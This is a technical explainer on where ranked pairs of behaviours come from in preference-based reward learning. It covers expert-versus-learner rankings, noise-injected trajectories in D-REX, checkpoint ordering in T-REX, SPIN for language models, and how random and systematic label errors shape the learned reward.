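# Where ranked pairs of behaviours for reward learning come from: the learner, altered trajectories, and annotators

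## What a ranked pair is and how a reward function is trained on it

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function computes the reward at each step, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensor readings captures the goal only roughly, and the robot often maximises the formula at the expense of the goal.

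One way round the problem is to fit the reward function to data, in this case ranked pairs. Each pair consists of two behaviours and a label that marks one of them as better or marks a tie. Whoever supplies the label does not have to score the behaviours or be able to produce a good one. But faults in the pairs carry over to the fitted function, so it matters where the pairs come from and how their labels go wrong.

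### The terms, with a robot at a door

For a robot arm that must open a door, the policy is the rule that chooses each movement based on camera and joint-sensor readings. One attempt from start to finish is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states (the positions of arm, handle and door), with or without the actions in between. A segment is a shorter stretch of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the gripper closes on the handle. "Behaviour" covers both, as well as a language model's written response.

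The true reward is the reward the designer wants. For a robot opening a door, it is high while the door swings open and low while the gripper scrapes the paint. In a simulator, a programmer can write the true reward down and check results against it, but elsewhere it is usually unknown. The reward model is a learned substitute, typically a neural network that takes a state, sometimes with an action, and outputs a number. The sum of these numbers over a behaviour is its total reward.

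Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The policy produced trajectories, people compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to all comparisons so far while its output served as the policy's reward. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

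### From a label to a reward

Let clip A show the gripper turning the handle and clip B show it merely touching the handle, and suppose the reward model currently gives them totals of 3 and 2. To hold those totals against a label, one needs a rule that converts them into a prediction. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A better than B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

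R stands for the total reward of a clip. If two clips have total rewards of 3 and 2, the probability that the first is preferred is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The cross-entropy loss measures the prediction's error as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If the label puts A first, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the label is reversed, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The two losses differ by the reward gap, here 1, so a reversed label adds more to the loss when the model is more confident. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which tends to raise the reward totals of winners and lower those of losers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment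 of deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The training can also include ties. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), a method for learning from a small number of labels, codes the label as 1 or 0 for a clear winner and 0.5 for a tie. A label of 0.5 weights the two possible losses equally, so the loss is lowest when the two totals are equal. Christiano and colleagues also let people mark two clips as incomparable, and dropped those pairs.

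Since only the difference enters the formula, totals of 103 and 102 give the same result as 3 and 2. A reward model's raw score therefore has no absolute meaning, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to zero mean and constant spread before training the policy on them. A constant added to the reward of every step cancels only if both clips have the same number of steps, so Park and colleagues cut both clips in a pair to the same length.

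The label also applies to a whole clip and doesn't identify which moment was the reason for it. If the arm moves fast in every clip where the handle turns, no number of these labels can show whether they were given for the turning or for the speed.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the model: preferences are transitive, a single scalar reward determines them, only the difference in reward matters, and pairs are independent of each other and of who annotated them. People sometimes violate each of these, which is why other models of human choice exist. Some violations can't be fixed within reward learning. For example, *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that no scalar reward can reproduce a cycle in which people rank A over B, B over C and C over A.

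### Where the behaviours come from and where the label comes from

A ranked pair requires two behaviours and someone or something to decide which is better. How to get the behaviours and how to rank them are separate choices, though descriptions of methods often don't distinguish them. The Python library imitation uses separate components for each. A trajectory generator runs the policy and a fragmenter cuts the results into pairs, while a preference gatherer supplies the labels.

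In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) varied the source of the rankings while keeping the source of the behaviours fixed. All their synthetic behaviours came from versions of an agent saved at successive stages of ordinary training. For Atari video games, they ranked the recordings by true score, then had crowd workers rank the same recordings. The workers' majority labels agreed with the true ranking on 63 to 88 percent of pairs. For simulated walking robots, they ranked behaviours by when they occurred in training instead of by true score, assuming that an agent does better later in training.

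In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced behaviours of varied quality by noise injection, which means replacing some of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They took the labels for ranking these behaviours from the true reward, not from the amount of noise.

The fact that justifies the label sorts the sources into three families:

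- Origin: the label follows from who produced the behaviour, so that the expert's way of opening the door ranks above the learner's.
- Alteration: somebody changes a behaviour for the worse on purpose and ranks the damaged copy below the original.
- Judgement: a person, a recorded score or a judging model decides between the two behaviours.

Ranking behaviours by when they were produced is a form of ranking by origin, since the time shows only which version of the learner was acting. One training run can draw on several sources. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) fit a reward function to rankings that place the expert above the learner, to automatically generated rankings, and to rankings from people or offline datasets. Each of the three justifications can fail. An expert can fumble the handle on an attempt where the learner gets it right, and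 a random extra movement can happen to help.

### What a wrong label does

Suppose A really is better than B, and that each of many labels on this comparison is wrong with probability e. Write d for the gap R(A) − R(B) and p for the Bradley-Terry probability at that gap. The average loss is

−(1 − e) ln p − e ln(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to d works out as p − (1 − e). The loss is therefore lowest where p = 1 − e, the point at which the predicted probability matches the share of right labels. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

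d = ln((1 − e) / e)

With 10 percent of labels wrong, the best-fitting gap is 2.20. At 30 percent it is 0.85, and at 50 percent it is zero, because the labels no longer carry information about which clip is better. Above 50 percent the gap is negative. With no wrong labels the formula has no finite answer, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so something else, such as a penalty on large weights, has to limit the gap.

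The calculation treats one comparison in isolation and assumes that, errors aside, the better clip always wins. If the labels already follow a Bradley-Terry model and some are then flipped at random, the gaps keep their order but shrink, and larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. At a flip rate of 10 percent, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.78 and a true gap of 5 becomes 2.14. Random errors can also cluster on close calls. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models this by dividing every gap by a "temperature". Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so a pair that was labelled correctly 90 percent of the time drops to 75 percent.

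There are two ways to correct for random flips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and the loss on any one label at about 3. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) instead changes the loss. It weights the loss on the recorded label by (1 − e), where e is the probability of a flip, subtracts e times the loss on the reversed label, and divides by (1 − 2e). On average, the result equals the loss on unflipped labels. The paper uses this loss for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on ranked pairs without a separate reward model, but it can also be used to train a reward function.

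Their analysis also shows how random error affects the bound on the estimation error. If a fraction e of the labels is flipped, the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), and it shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the bound for error-free labels thus takes about 1.6 times as many pairs when 10 percent of labels are flipped, 6.25 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent. These multiples hold for a simplified class of policies and a known flip rate, so they are a rough guide to how the number of pairs needed grows, rather than an estimate of how many to collect in practice.

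In experiments, reward learning generally tolerates a good deal of random error. Brown and colleagues swapped neighbours in a ranked list of walking trajectories and found their method fairly robust with up to about 15 percent of pairs in the wrong order. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, but the results still followed the predicted scaling trend, though slightly less closely.

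In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the shrinking gap by reversing between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons of chatbot replies, and training reward models on the result. The average reward gap halved at 16 percent reversed labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33 percent for one with 2 billion. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy in picking the preferred reply by less than one percentage point. The formula explains why accuracy fell so little at first: it depends only on the sign of the gap, which can stay correct even when the gap is much smaller.

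With 50 percent of the labels reversed, Wu's scores should have been flat or patternless. Instead, their correlation with reply length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with the original labels. A reward function can come to depend on a surface feature such as length when the labels carry no information about which reply is better.

### Errors that follow a feature

Suppose now that the people labelling the door clips value fast movement as much as one unit of reward. Clip A opens the door a little further than clip B, for a true reward gap of 0.5, but A is slow and B is fast. The labels then follow a gap of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so people prefer A only 38 percent of the time and the majority is wrong. Across all pairs, the reward function that best fits the labels is the true reward plus a bonus for speed. Collecting more labels from the same people only makes the estimate of that bonus more precise. A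 policy trained on this reward will move fast to earn the bonus.

This is systematic label error. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) draw the same contrast for annotators under strain. Mood effects average out as labels accumulate if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. But a persistent shift in one direction does not average out, and it can enter the learned reward even if the annotators never influence one another. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and nobody yet knows how large the effect is. Length bias is better documented, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reviews work in which reward models favoured longer answers that were no more helpful.

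A consistent error does little damage if it cancels in the comparison. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which uses graded labels, systematically shifting the rating scale barely changed accuracy. Random labels did more harm. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from 0.80 when a quarter of the labels were random to 0.53, about chance, when all of them were.

Where the errors fall can matter as much as their number. Wu reversed 30 percent of labels in two further ways. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is a little surprising, because a reversed label is a bigger error when the gap is wide. Wu attributes the result to close pairs driving a disproportionate part of the learning.

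A reward model can learn a wrong feature even when every label is correct. Tien and colleagues trained one on 52,326 pairs, labelled using the true reward, for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. It ranked 97.6 percent of unseen pairs correctly. But nearly all the recorded spoons had approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance, and the model learned the signed one. The policy trained on this model pushed the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, because a negative distance scored better than zero. It succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 99 percent for a policy trained on the true reward. On a second task, scratching an itch, the success rate was 97 percent with the true reward and about 1 percent with the learned one, and a larger training set did not fix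 this.

The error came from the choice of behaviours, so more frontal approaches could not have exposed it, but pairs in which the spoon overshoots the mouth could have. Tien and colleagues also found that label noise, including random flips of 10 percent of the labels, made such mistakes worse while test accuracy stayed high. So although random error is the milder kind, it is harmless only to the extent that the pairs already distinguish the right feature from others that occur with it.

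### What rankings add to demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, infers a reward function from demonstrations alone by looking for one that makes the demonstrated behaviour close to optimal. Brown and colleagues point out that this rules out little, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. A single ranked pair without a tie rules out the zero reward, because the two behaviours must have different total rewards.

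Demonstrations also don't rank the behaviours that are worse than the ones demonstrated. Fifty recordings of an expert opening the door do not show whether touching the handle is better than waving at the wall, and a learner that cannot yet open the door needs that comparison. Sikchi and colleagues point out that even unlimited expert data does not imply a total ordering of trajectories, whereas preferences can. For similar reasons, methods that rely on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) observes.

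An agent trained on ranked demonstrations can sometimes outperform the best of them. Using true rankings of mediocre Atari play, Brown and colleagues trained agents that beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout, their agent averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration. Sikchi and colleagues note that learning a reward function over many dimensions takes a large number of preferences, even if each one is much easier to collect than an expert demonstration.

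## Ranking the learner's behaviour below the expert's

A ranked pair can combine a recording of an expert opening the door with a clip of the learner trying to open it. Early in training, the learner's arm mostly flails, so any clip of it can be ranked below any clip of the expert without anyone watching either one. The number of pairs depends only on how long the learner can run. However, the ranking is correct only while the learner is worse than the expert, so it becomes less reliable as training improves the learner.

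### The loop

Sikchi and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which a policy and a reward function take turns:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Label this behaviour as worse than the expert's.
3. Refit the reward function to that label.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the refitted reward.
5. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

The reward function usually has to be fitted more than once. If the first pairs rank an expert opening a door above a learner flailing, the reward function only has to separate those two behaviours, so it might also give a high score to an arm that rests on the handle. The policy then learns to rest its arm there. In the next round, clips of resting are ranked below the expert's, and the reward function has to separate resting on the handle from turning it. Each round therefore trains the reward function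 on what the learner still does differently from the expert.

In Sikchi and colleagues' implementation, a round usually takes 1,000 policy updates, and the reward network trains until its loss on a held-out tenth of the data stops falling. They pad runs that end early, for example because of a fall, so that all trajectories have the same length. Most of their experiments use only the expert's states, not its actions, which helps when the expert and the learner have different bodies.

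### Adversarial imitation is the same loop

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is an older method that trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the expert's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) trains the policy to minimise log D over its steps, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the learner. This moves the policy towards states and actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

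To see the ranking in this, write the method as a contest over a reward function f:

min over policies, max over f: (average f on the expert's steps) − (average f on the learner's steps)

The inner step picks the reward function that puts the expert furthest above the learner, and the outer step picks the policy that makes this gap smallest. If the true reward is among the candidates, the gap under the true reward can be no larger than the one the inner step finds. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the full objective in terms of costs, with a penalty on the cost function and a bonus for policies that act unpredictably. With GAIL's choice of penalty, the method minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's visit distributions, which is zero only when the two are identical.

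Sikchi and colleagues call the inner step the supremum loss and treat GAIL and several of its relatives as ranking games whose only label places the expert above the learner. They replace this loss partly because it cannot use a comparison between two mediocre behaviours. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, does not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because GAIL does not recover the expert's reward function. The ranking game has much the same problem.

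### The ranking game's loss and its best fit

Instead of making the gap as large as possible, the ranking game aims for a gap of fixed size k. The reward model regresses every state the learner visits to 0 and every state the expert visits to k:

L = average of R(s)² over the learner's states + average of (R(s) − k)² over the expert's states

Many states occur in both sets, so the model has to compromise. Let E be the share of the expert's visits that fall on some state, and let A be the share of the learner's. The part of the loss that depends on the reward r at that state is

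A r² + E (r − k)²

Its slope is 2Ar + 2E(r − k), which is zero at

r = k E / (E + A)

The best score for a state is therefore k times the expert's share of the combined visits. If k = 10 and a state accounts for 30 percent of the expert's visits and 10 percent of the learner's, its best score is 10 × 30/40 = 7.5. A state that only the expert visits scores 10, and one that only the learner visits scores 0. If neither visits a state, the loss does not constrain its score, which then depends on how the network generalises from other states.

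Once the learner visits each state as often as the expert does, every state scores 5. The label still ranks the expert first, but it no longer gives any information about which states are better. A new policy trained on only this final reward function would receive the same reward in every state. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns effective policies but not reusable, robust reward functions.

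The loss also measures progress. When the best score is substituted into the formula, each state contributes k²EA/(E + A). At k = 10, these contributions add up to 0 when the learner and the expert share no states, and to 50 when their visits are identical. A loss near 50 on held-out data means the reward model does no better than a constant score of 5.

### The performance bound

Theorem 4.1 of Sikchi and colleagues limits how far the learner's true performance can be from the expert's when the game settles:

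|J(expert) − J(learner)| ≤ (4 R_E / (1 − γ)) × √( ((1 − γ) ε_π + 4 R_max √(2 ε_r)) / k )

J is the expected total of true reward, with later steps discounted by a factor γ just below 1. R_E is the highest true reward per step and R_max the highest learned one. The policy error ε_π is the amount by which the policy falls short of the best return available on the learned reward. The reward error ε_r covers fitting to a finite sample, and the theorem assumes that the estimated loss is off by at most 2R_max²ε_r. (The main text prints the inner root as √ε_r, while the proof arrives at √(2ε_r), as above.)

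The theorem assumes that the game has reached an equilibrium, where the reward model fits the current policy's pairs and the policy is nearly optimal for that reward model. It also assumes that the true reward is bounded and that the reward model can represent it. The proof further assumes finitely many states and actions. If the reward depends only on states, the bound holds without a record of the expert's actions.

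The proof starts with the best-fitting reward function, under which the expert's average score exceeds the learner's by k times a divergence between their visits. If the learner's policy is nearly optimal for that function, the gap in scores is small, so the divergence must be small too. Two policies with similar visits collect similar amounts of any bounded reward, including the unknown true one.

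The guarantee is numerically weak. Take γ = 0.99, a true reward of at most 1 per step, and k = R_max = 10, so that the true return can't exceed 100. Suppose the policy falls 1 percent short of the highest possible learned return of 1,000, so ε_π = 10. With a perfectly fitted reward, the bound allows a difference of 40. If the estimated loss is off by 0.02, the bound rises to 103 and rules out nothing. The theorem is more useful for showing that smaller errors and a larger k bring the learner closer to the expert. It limits the absolute difference, so it also limits how far the learner can outperform the expert.

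In practice, intermediate values of k worked best, and k = 10 did better than the others. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that the scale of the reward affects how easily the policy can learn.

The experiments used simulated robots with a single expert trajectory and no expert actions, and scored performance on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert. On Humanoid, the hardest body, two variants of the ranking game reached 97 and 94, while a version of GAIL without actions reached 4. Most of that difference does not come from the loss, since the supremum loss reached 94 and 91 on Humanoid when used in the ranking game's training procedure. The loss seems to matter more on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the ranking game scored 99 and 93 and the supremum loss scored 82 and 78. However, the ranking-game runs also used extra rankings interpolated between learner and expert, so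 this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss.

### Keeping only the current learner, or its whole history

The two variants differ in which of the learner's behaviours stay in the data. In PAL ("policy as leader"), each round discards the older pairs and refits the reward almost completely to the current policy's behaviour. The policy then takes only a few steps before the next refit. In RAL ("reward as leader"), the pairs from all earlier policies stay in the data, so each new batch changes the reward only a little. GAIL resembles PAL in this respect, and discriminator-actor-critic, a later off-policy relative of GAIL, resembles RAL.

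The best-fit formula shows how keeping the learner's past behaviour changes the reward. Suppose the expert makes 30 percent of its visits to a state, and the learner has just risen from 10 percent to 30 percent. Under PAL, the two shares are equal and the state scores 5. If half of RAL's stored behaviour dates from before the rise, the learner's average share is 20 percent, and the state scores 10 × 30/50 = 6. The reward still favours the expert's states because the old behaviour was worse than the expert's, and the labels ranking it lower remain correct after the learner has caught up.

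To compare the variants, Sikchi and colleagues changed the task for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after 100,000 steps of training. In one test, they replaced the demonstrations with ones that hopped backwards. PAL adapted faster because RAL first had to unlearn the rankings from its history. In the other test, they made the robot 1.2 times as heavy but kept the same goal, and RAL adapted faster. They attribute this to RAL having learned a reward that held across many states, while PAL's was accurate only around the learner's recent behaviour.

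These are single changes to a single robot, so they support at most a rule of thumb. PAL looks like the better choice if the demonstrations may change during training, and RAL if the robot or its surroundings may change.

### Ranking later checkpoints above earlier ones

A learner can also supply both behaviours in a pair. If it improves with practice, its later behaviour ranks above its earlier behaviour, and no expert is needed. Brown and colleagues ranked their walking robots this way, by training time. They recorded one trajectory of 1,000 steps from each checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved after every fifth training step. T-REX is their method for learning a reward from ranked demonstrations, and they gave it the trajectories ranked once by training time and once by true reward.

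The table gives the average distance that the trained robots travelled. A higher stage means that the set included better demonstrations.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true reward | T-REX, ranked by time | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 | 7.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 | 8.42 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 | 26.28 |
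| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 | 8.09 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 | 10.99 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 | 12.63 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 | 0.95 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 | 5.84 |

With rankings by time, the trained robot went further than the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets. Brown and colleagues write that these policies also beat GAIL everywhere except on Ant 2, but in their figures GAIL is ahead on Hopper 3 as well. The results behind some of the averages vary widely, with a standard deviation of 57 for HalfCheetah 3 and one larger than the mean for Ant 1. The failure on Ant 2 is weak evidence against ranking by time, since the true ranking failed there too.

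The method depends on steady improvement. Twelve checkpoints, for example, form 66 pairs. If the seventh checkpoint is a one-off failure, worse than all the others, its six pairs with earlier checkpoints have the wrong label. That is 9 percent of the pairs, less than the roughly 15 percent of random errors that T-REX tolerated. If the agent instead improves up to the eighth checkpoint and then collapses, the last four checkpoints might be better than the first but worse than the second. Each of the four would then wrongly rank above seven better checkpoints, which makes 28 wrong pairs, or 42 percent. These errors are also systematic, because they all favour whatever the agent does after the collapse.

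Long stretches without progress cause a different problem. In the racing game Enduro, the agent that Brown and colleagues used for their demonstrations scored nothing until after 3,000 training steps, so they took recordings only from step 3,100 onwards. Ranking the earlier recordings by time would have labelled the later one as better in hundreds of pairs that may have been tied. The agent's movements can still change while its score does not, for instance by becoming less jerky, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn to reward the change.

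Ranking checkpoints by time can also be circular. The checkpoints in these tests improved because the agent trained on the true reward. If the agent trains on the learned reward instead, later checkpoints are better only to the extent that the learned reward is already right, and ranking them by time reinforces the learned reward's errors. Recordings of a person practising a skill avoid this problem, as would any learner whose progress somebody has confirmed independently. D-REX, a successor to T-REX, doesn't need a learning run because it ranks behaviours by the amount of noise injected into the policy.

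### Language models that rank their own answers lower

For a language model, the expert's behaviour can be a set of reference answers to prompts. Models usually learn from these through supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each reference answer. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) adds a ranking. In its method, SPIN, the model answers the same prompts, and each reference answer is ranked above the model's own. The model trains on these pairs, and the updated model then generates the lower-ranked answers for the next round.

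One pair concerns how commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer names buses as the traditional choice, with the caveat that it has no current data. The model's answer gives exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which may well be made up. The label correctly ranks the reference answer higher, and no annotator had to check the figures.

SPIN has no separate reward network. The reward of an answer y is

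r(y) = λ ln( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

where p_old is the probability of the answer under the model that wrote the losing answers, p_new is its probability under the model in training, and λ sets the scale. The loss is the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy on the difference between the two rewards. For this loss and under idealised conditions, Chen and colleagues show that each round multiplies the probability of an answer by

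(p_data / p_old)^(1/λ)

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here p_data is the answer's probability in the reference data. With λ = 2, an answer that is four times as likely in the data as in the model doubles in weight. When the model matches the data, the factor is 1 for every answer and training stops.

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and used 50,000 prompts. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the gains then shrank towards zero. Chen and colleagues describe the reference answers as human, but those in this experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models produced. The expert was therefore another language model, and SPIN moved the learner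 towards its answers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of reference answers limits performance. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) explicitly connects SPIN to GAIL. It proves that SPIN with a linear loss minimises the total variation distance between the model's answers and the expert's, and that the logistic version amounts to minimising a Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Because SPIN trains the model to imitate the expert, more rounds cannot improve it indefinitely.

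Later work also found that training can go wrong before the model reaches the ceiling. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that if the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, the two rewards cancel whatever the model does. The loss is then constant, so every policy minimises it, and further training can make the model drift or get worse. *SPACE* (2025) reports that SPIN and two similar self-play methods improved on the base model but got worse after a peak, whereas Chen and colleagues had seen their gains level off without a fall. In the *SPACE* experiments, which used a different loss, having the latest model write new answers helped much more than training further on the old ones.

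The second problem Wang and colleagues describe comes from the ratio in the reward. If training raises the probability of a reference answer from 0.001 to 0.002 while the model's own answer stays at 0.1, the reference answer gets the higher reward because its probability doubled. But the model is still 50 times as likely to produce its own answer. In their SPIN runs, the reference answers earned higher rewards but ended up less likely than the model's own answers.

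Their remedy, T-SPIN, removes the old model from the reward, which becomes a multiple of ln p_new(y). It also adds a second ranking based on time, which places the current model's answer above the initial model's. The loss therefore keeps some signal once the current answers are as good as the reference answers. With a quarter of the reference answers, T-SPIN matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on the full set. But the added ranking assumes that the current model has improved on the initial one for every prompt, which the training loop does not check.

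### How the labels fail and how to notice

A learner can catch up with the expert in two ways. The harmless one is to end up doing the same things, which makes the label uninformative and flattens the reward. A classifier can then no longer tell their behaviour apart on held-out clips, and the loss in the ranking game approaches k²/2. This is the time to stop training or add another source of rankings.

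If the learner finds a better way to do the task than the expert's, the label ranking its behaviour lower is false, but the learned reward still strongly favours the expert's. Suppose the learner finds that pushing the door open with its elbow is faster, and spends 20 percent of its time in that position compared with the expert's 5 percent. With k = 10, the position scores 10 × 5/(5 + 20) = 2, and the next policy update moves the learner away from it. In a simulator, this problem shows up as a fall in the true reward while the learner keeps getting closer to the expert. Outside a simulator, someone has to watch a few pairs of clips without knowing which is the learner's. If the classifier separates the clips easily but the viewer often prefers the learner's, the labels are wrong and the reward function is training the learner to copy the expert's style.

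A flawed expert causes the same error from the start. If the expert scrapes the paint every time it opens the door, scraping earns a high score until the learner scrapes just as often. In the comparison by Brown and colleagues, GAIL stayed below the best demonstration in all three HalfCheetah sets and both Ant sets. It also did so in all eight Atari games, but this is weaker evidence for a ceiling because earlier work had found that such methods fail on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations. On Hopper, GAIL travelled further than the best demonstration in all three sets, so the ceiling is a tendency that follows from the objective, and imperfect training can leave the learner above or below it. The sign of this problem is a learner that levels off near the expert's performance and repeats the expert's particular mistakes.

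Good states can also lose reward because the learner visits them. If a learner can reach the door handle but not turn it, it might spend 60 percent of its time there, while the expert spends only 10 percent. Reaching the handle then scores 10 × 10/70 = 1.4, even though it is necessary for opening the door. The score recovers as the learner moves on, but more slowly in RAL, where the old visits stay in the data. Plotting the learned reward along the expert's trajectory after each round can reveal this problem. A dip at a step the expert needs, particularly one the learner has recently mastered, comes from the learner's visits.

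## Making behaviour worse on purpose and ranking it lower

A label that ranks a learner below an expert becomes false once the learner overtakes the expert. Making a policy worse on purpose avoids this problem. If a program replaces half the movements of a door-opening policy with random ones, the altered policy will almost certainly do worse than the original, even if the original was mediocre. Nobody has to watch the clips to rank them, but the labels depend on the assumption that the alteration makes the behaviour worse at the task and doesn't just make it look different.

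### D-REX step by step

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, built a full training method on this assumption. Disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX) has five steps:

1. Clone the demonstrations. A network learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. The cloned policy usually performs about as well as the demonstrator does on average.
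2. Inject noise. At noise level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε and the cloned action otherwise. Record several trajectories at each of a series of rising levels.
3. Rank by noise level, so that every trajectory is above all those recorded with more noise.
4. Fit a reward function to these rankings with T-REX's Bradley-Terry loss.
5. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning on the fitted reward.

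For two simulated robots, D-REX cloned a single demonstration of 1,000 steps and recorded 5 trajectories at each of 20 noise levels. The resulting 100 trajectories form 4,950 pairs. D-REX treats trajectories from the same noise level as equal, which rules out 200 pairs and leaves 4,750 ranked ones. No human judged any of them, and every label depends on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour.

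Brown and colleagues tested the assumption by plotting average performance against noise for the two robots and seven Atari games. Performance fell almost steadily to the level of a random policy. They also give a theoretical argument that counts wrong actions. If the cloned policy picks the best action in a share β of states, and a random action is almost never the best one, the expected share of wrong actions is

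1 − β(1 − ε)

With β = 0.6, the share rises from 40 percent without noise to 70 percent at ε = 0.5 and 100 percent at ε = 1. In a long trajectory, the actual share stays close to these averages.

The noisier of two short clips often does not have more wrong actions, and D-REX cuts the robots' trajectories into clips of at most 50 steps. Under the same simplified model, when two 50-step clips have noise levels of 40 and 45 percent, the noisier clip has fewer wrong actions about a third of the time. At 40 and 70 percent, this happens less than 2 percent of the time. For the robots, Brown and colleagues dropped every pair whose noise levels were less than 30 percentage points apart, and found that this made training more stable. Of the 4,750 pairs of full trajectories, 2,625 have noise levels at least that far apart.

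The argument is incomplete even for long trajectories, because it is based only on the number of mistakes, not their effects. A random twitch while the arm is still far from the door has almost no effect, but the same twitch during the grasp can make the arm lose the handle.

### How much 4,750 pairs can settle

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the angle of the door and the speed of the arm. Each correct ranking rules out all the weights that would give the losing trajectory a higher total. Brown and colleagues show that if the rankings were a random sample of all true rankings, each would eliminate about half of the wrong candidates still left. The number of rankings needed to eliminate x percent of them is then

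k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

For 99 percent this gives 6.6, so seven rankings would be enough. By that count, 4,750 pairs should leave almost nothing undecided.

But pairs made by noise are far from a random sample. Let Φ(ε) be the average feature totals at noise level ε, and suppose that these totals move in a straight line from the clone's values to the random policy's as the noise increases. The difference between any two levels is then a multiple of Φ(0) − Φ(1), so all 4,750 pairs eliminate exactly the same candidates. Real feature totals follow a curve, and trajectories at the same noise level differ, so the extra pairs do add some information. Even so, a wrong reward function that agrees with the first few pairs is likely to agree with most of the others. For example, if noise makes the door open less and the arm jerkier, every pair is consistent with a reward for opening the door and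 with a reward for moving smoothly.

Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can sample random constraints on an unknown reward, and they offer noise as a practical way to get varied rankings.

They also prove a condition under which the new policy is sure to beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible return by more than

e_Φ + 2e_R / (1 − γ)

Here e_R is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and e_Φ is the largest difference in any discounted feature total between the new policy and the optimal one. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the true reward is at most 1 per step, and e_R is at most 0.01, the second term is at most 2, while the highest possible return is 100. That leaves plenty of room to improve on a mediocre demonstrator. But e_R covers every state, including those that no noisy trajectory visited, and the rankings don't limit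 the error there.

### What the trained agents scored

Brown and colleagues used demonstrations from agents they had partially trained on the true reward. For each task, they trained three D-REX policies from different random seeds and reported the best policy's average performance over 20 episodes. Choosing the best policy requires the true reward, so the results show what the method can achieve rather than what a user without that reward should expect.

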